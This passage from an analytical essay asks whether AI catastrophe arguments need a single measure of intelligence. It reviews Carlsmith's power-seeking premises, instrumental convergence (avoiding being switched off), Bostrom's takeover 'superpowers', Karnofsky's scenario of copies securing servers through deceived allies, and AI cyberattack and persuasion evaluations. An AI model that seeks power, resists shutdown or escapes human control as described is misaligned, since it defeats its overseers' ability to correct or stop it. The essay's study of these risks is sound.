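Thorstad also objects that good ideas get harder to find. This objection avoids the problem of units because we can count both researchers and transistors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a large fall in research productivity, but it doesn't put $r$ below 1. Research effort doubled about four times over that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of transistors. Ideas can get much harder to find and still come fast enough to keep a loop accelerating. Chips also need factories, which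 slow the loop for reasons unrelated to ideas, and software may have a very different $r$.

### Is the loop already running?

By 2026 AI developers were using their own models to build the next ones, so the question was no longer purely theoretical. But even a lot of help from a model may speed up the work only slightly.

Suppose an AI instantly did a quarter of a company's research work, and the people who used to do that part moved to the rest. The team would finish in 75% of the time, a speed-up of 1.33 times. To double the speed this way, the AI would have to take over half the work, with no time spent supervising it. This calculation leaves out research the AI could do that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

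Measuring the AI's share of real research also requires deciding how much weight to give each task, such as writing a routine piece of code or choosing which experiment to run. If AI takes over the routine tasks first, its share can rise quickly while people still do the work that limits progress.

Measurements of individual programmers show little sign of runaway growth. According to Lewis, METR's time horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain. But Lewis also reports that several programmers have told him they no longer write code by hand, a change that the time horizon graph doesn't show either.

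*AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same difficulty, recommends tracking real quantities such as AI usage, economic impact and investment. These have proper units, but extending their trends can be just as misleading. One reply to Lewis pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

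The most direct evidence for the feedback loop would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Developers have been adding both as fast as they can, so if progress sped up, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the AI systems' own work or the added researchers and chips had caused it.

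## Catastrophe arguments that need only particular abilities

Some people who warn about AI catastrophe describe what could happen once machines are good enough at particular things, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or running companies. They don't predict an intelligence explosion or rely on any overall amount of intelligence. Their arguments require only a threshold, a level of one ability above which the danger begins.

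### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed arguments of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.
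2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
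6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to over 10% a year later.

Only the first premise sets a standard of ability. A system has advanced capabilities if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that, done very well, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Superhuman skill at chess doesn't count. The system can consist of many smaller ones working together, and he says it need not be a superintelligence or match human abilities in general.

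Applying this definition only requires comparing a machine with the best people on each task. Like Russell, Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks we can still compare clear cases, just as we can compare a mansion with a shack. He invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating.

The definition leaves open which tasks, and how many, are enough, and Carlsmith points out that the tasks that give power change with society and technology. He deliberately sets the bar low, so that it admits some systems too weak to threaten anyone, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. A machine may beat every human hacker and still be unable to disempower anybody, so the fifth premise is much harder to establish than the first. Carlsmith is similarly cautious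 about the comparison with chimpanzees, noting that they are much more intelligent than mice but never had the fate of mice in their hands.

### Why a capable machine might seek power

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are about what machines will try to do. They draw on two ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, neither of which requires a scale of intelligence.

The **orthogonality thesis** is that a system's abilities don't determine its goals. In Bostrom's version, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis works just as well without levels, so Kelly could deny that they exist and still accept it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, refers only to cognitive abilities, which it describes as "largely independent" of final goals. For example, a programmer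 could make a chess program look for the quickest way to lose, and it would calculate as well as before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a similar idea in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Excellent predictors will tend to agree because there is only one world to predict, but two excellent generals may be steering towards opposite outcomes. Developers can therefore correct a machine's predictions by checking them against the facts, but they have no comparable test of whether it has the goals they wanted.

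The orthogonality thesis implies only that a capable machine could have bad goals. Developers choose how to train the machine, so anyone who expects bad goals also has to argue that training will often go wrong, which is Carlsmith's third premise.

**Instrumental convergence** is the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power and from not being switched off. Carlsmith defines power as the sort of thing that helps many agents with different objectives, and he thinks that machines of the right kind will by default have a reason to seek it.

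He requires two abilities for this. The machine must make plans using a model of the world, and that model must let it answer, about as well as people can, questions such as what would happen if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo plans very well, but its model contains only a Go board, so it has no reason to seek more computers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. These are again thresholds, and a machine can pass some without passing others.

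### Needing every ability or only one

Suppose danger depends on five abilities, each with a 60% chance of passing its threshold by some date. One person argues that catastrophe requires all five, and another argues that any one is enough. How worried each should be depends on whether the abilities rise together.

If the abilities are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.6^5, or about 8%, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. If they are perfectly correlated, they all pass or all fail, so both chances are 60%.

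| Correlation between any two abilities | All five pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.73 | 35% | 82% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

The two middle rows assume that each ability follows a bell curve across the machines we might end up with. The 0.73 is the average correlation between benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's sample of language models. It is only a rough guide, because those benchmarks didn't test hacking or persuasion, and the spread between existing models isn't the same as our uncertainty about future ones.

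In every row, a machine passes three thresholds on average. Uneven ability in this example therefore weakens arguments that need a machine to have every ability at once and strengthens arguments that need only one, without making machines less capable on average. Kelly predicts that machines will stay uneven, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If they are right, we have less reason to fear a machine that surpasses us at everything but more reason to expect one that surpasses us at something dangerous.

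Uneven ability makes one part of Carlsmith's argument easier to satisfy, because his definition of advanced capability requires ability at only "some set of tasks". It makes other parts harder to satisfy, because the same system must also plan and understand power, and the fifth premise requires its abilities to be enough to defeat people who resist.

The calculation also assumes that all five thresholds are equally hard to pass. If the chances are instead 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%, they still average 60%. With perfect correlation, a machine that passes the hardest threshold passes them all, so the chance of passing all five is 30% and the chance of passing at least one is 90%. Abilities that rise together can therefore cross their danger thresholds years apart, so a strong general factor in benchmark scores doesn't show that the dangerous abilities will arrive together.

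### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom names six abilities that would be particularly useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists them with their uses:

| Superpower | What the machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
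| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, computers and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Whether an ability counts as a superpower depends on the abilities of other agents, so the level required can change. A machine that could break into any computer in 2026 would lose its hacking superpower if defenders used similar machines to repair their software. Bostrom's list therefore requires that agents can be ranked on each ability, with the machine well ahead of everyone who might oppose it, but not that they can be ranked on intelligence as a whole.

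Bostrom also thinks that a machine with one of these abilities could use it to obtain others. For instance, a machine skilled at AI research might give itself social skills. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader called intelligence amplification much more important than the rest, and another replied that other routes might work too. A machine superb at manipulating people could get human researchers to improve it, and one superb at hacking could steal money to hire them.

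If passing any one of the five thresholds eventually lets the machine pass the other four, then with independent abilities the chance of passing all five rises from 8% to 99%. In that case, even people who think that catastrophe requires every ability should worry about the first threshold the machine passes.

But having one ability isn't always enough to acquire the others. Some people have been extraordinarily rich or persuasive, and could hire experts in everything else, without taking over the world. Stealing money, hiring staff and training a new model all take time, and somebody may notice. These examples aren't decisive, because a machine, unlike a person, can copy itself and might be able to improve itself. But the case then depends mostly on skill at AI research, the ability at the centre of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

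One commenter on the chapter had a simpler worry. A narrow system for planning wars or trading shares could work inside an army or hedge fund, where people would want it to succeed and might see no reason to stop it until it had done great damage.

### Persuasion, hacking and biology

Arguments about misuse don't need Carlsmith's premises about machines' motives, because a person supplies the harmful goal. They need only a machine that greatly increases what a malicious person can do in one field. Felten predicted in his 2017 post for CITP that machines would surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and tests in three fields that matter for misuse fit his prediction.

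The clearest result is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

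The AI changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

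This is the standard in Carlsmith's definition, which is to outperform the best humans on a task. But the AI's advantage seems to come from speed, since it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. So a machine can pass the threshold without having better arguments, and asking whether it was more intelligent than a debater would not have predicted the result well.

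Carlsmith's definition also requires the task to give significant power, and the evidence for this is weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were also strangers who had agreed to talk, which is unlike most politics. A campaign could make up for a small effect by repeating the conversation cheaply, but only with people willing to keep reading.

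Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated cyberattacks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must carry out 32 steps to take over the entire network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, in April 2026. It couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

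AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed both simulations, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The institute also estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. Lewis's objections to the time horizon apply to this estimate, because it depends on how long each task takes a person, but not to the simulations, where a model either takes over the network or doesn't.

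The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional, but the threshold is no less worrying, because two companies' models had reached it.

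The evidence from biology supports the opposite conclusion. Language models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, which suggests that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners do the laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the best available language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

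Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Of the people with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, but chance could explain the difference. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that the models were useless. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026. But the trial shows that answering biology questions well and helping a beginner complete an experiment are different abilities with different thresholds. Someone judging the danger from the test scores would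 have expected a much bigger effect.

Models beat the best human persuaders in text conversations and took over undefended networks before anyone had shown that they substantially help beginners with laboratory biology. A warning about AI hacking doesn't depend on a warning about AI and biology, and isn't strengthened by one.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that machines could defeat humanity without being more capable than we are. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. The number of copies would equal 5–10% of the world's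 working-age population and be over a hundred times the number of personnel in the American armed forces.

The copies could earn money, buy more computers and run still more copies. Karnofsky answers the objection that people could unplug them by describing how they might secure a base of their own, for example on servers rented by human allies they had paid or deceived. He assumes for the sake of argument that the machines cooperate with one another and want to overthrow us, and he leaves the question of why they would to a later essay.

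A newer estimate assumes fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 developers could run millions of instances of a powerful model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million such instances would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei notes that waiting for the physical world may slow them down.

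This argument uses a ratio scale, but only for the number of workers, which we can count. Its only claim about intelligence is that each copy reaches a threshold, matching a person at every task a remote worker might do. The argument therefore needs many abilities at once, and uneven ability weakens it. Copies also share weaknesses. In a team of ten people, somebody can usually do what the others can't, but if one copy of a model can't read a circuit diagram, neither can a hundred million. The copies might still hire people to do it, so a gap would weaken the argument only if they couldn't pay someone to fill it.

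### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that happens without a sudden jump in AI ability or machines plotting against us. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers' pay accounts for about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

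If machines replace people at most of this work, the reason disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, and a company that can hire capable AI workers needn't fear a strike. Kulveit and colleagues think that these losses would reinforce one another, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to steer society or, in the worst case, to secure food and energy.

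A machine can replace a worker without being more intelligent than the worker. A translator can lose her job to a program that translates slightly worse at a hundredth of the price. Employers compare cost and quality one task at a time, so the argument needs only a ranking of workers and machines on each task, not an overall score for intelligence.

This argument does need machines to have a broad range of abilities. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to be more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions". In a simple model they include, wages at first rise as machines take over more tasks, presumably because the remaining tasks become more valuable, but collapse before machines can do everything. If Kelly is right that people will always do some things better, much depends on whether those things are valuable and common enough to employ most people, since a few thousand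 irreplaceable surgeons wouldn't give everyone else much influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, challenges another premise, shared by its two main examples, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Voters could also interrupt the process, for instance by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and states under competitive pressure will resist, and that any that hold back will lose to their rivals. This disagreement is about politics, so a better measure of intelligence wouldn't resolve it.

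### Controlling what outthinks us

The broadest argument of this kind is that people can't control a machine that outthinks them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, losing control of it is the default outcome. By superhuman they mean better than people at almost every kind of prediction and steering.

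Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that intelligence is one number. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they grant that animal intelligence isn't, but say there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". They also admit, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that they can't formally define generality.

They do have a partial answer to the problem of weights. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance of rain. If a judge scored you by the probability you gave to whatever happened, you would do best by claiming to be certain of rain, because you would average 0.8, against 0.68 for an honest 80%. If the judge instead used the natural logarithm of that probability, an honest 80% would average −0.50 and an exaggerated 90% would average −0.54, while claiming certainty would score minus infinity if it stayed dry. The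 logarithm also gives the same total whether we treat rain and wind as one question or two. It therefore lets us score predictions on a given list of questions without arbitrary weights, though somebody still has to choose the questions.

Outthinking people at one thing isn't enough to escape their control. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human whatever the human does, "short of turning Stockfish off". Because we can turn it off, we control it completely even though we lose every game. To escape our control, a machine would have to outthink us at whatever determines whether we can inspect it, confine it, correct it or switch it off.

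So the argument needs something close to dominance, but only on the abilities that matter for control. A machine that was better than us at all of these would be hard to contain whatever its other weaknesses. Carlsmith points out that we have an advantage chimpanzees didn't, because developers choose how to train their machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't save us, because training that reliably improves a machine's predictions doesn't reliably give it the goals we intended. People who disagree with them about training can still accept everything they say about intelligence.

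Kelly claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and forecasts that no single machine will surpass us at everything. The table shows how the claim and the forecast affect these arguments differently, with the intelligence explosion included for comparison.

| Argument | Least structure it needs | Does it fail if "smarter than humans" is meaningless? | Effect if machines' abilities stay uneven |
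|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | None | No | None |
| Instrumental convergence | Thresholds for planning and for understanding power | No | Some very able machines will have no motive to seek power |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking argument | Thresholds on tasks that give power | No | Strengthens the claim that machines will have some dangerous ability, weakens the claim that they will prevail |
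| Bostrom's superpowers | Order on each ability | No | Strengthens it if one superpower can buy the others, otherwise weakens it |
| Misuse in hacking, persuasion or biology | Threshold on one ability | No | Strengthens it |
| Karnofsky's many copies | Thresholds on all remote work, and a count of copies | No | Weakens it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Order on each task, by cost and quality | No | Delays it, or prevents it if enough valuable work remains |
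| Yudkowsky and Soares on control | Near-dominance on the abilities that decide control | No | Weakens it if the gaps are in those abilities |
| Intelligence explosion | Interval scale, or a ratio scale for percentage growth | Yes, unless its defenders restate it in countable units | Weakens it if skill at AI research doesn't bring other abilities |
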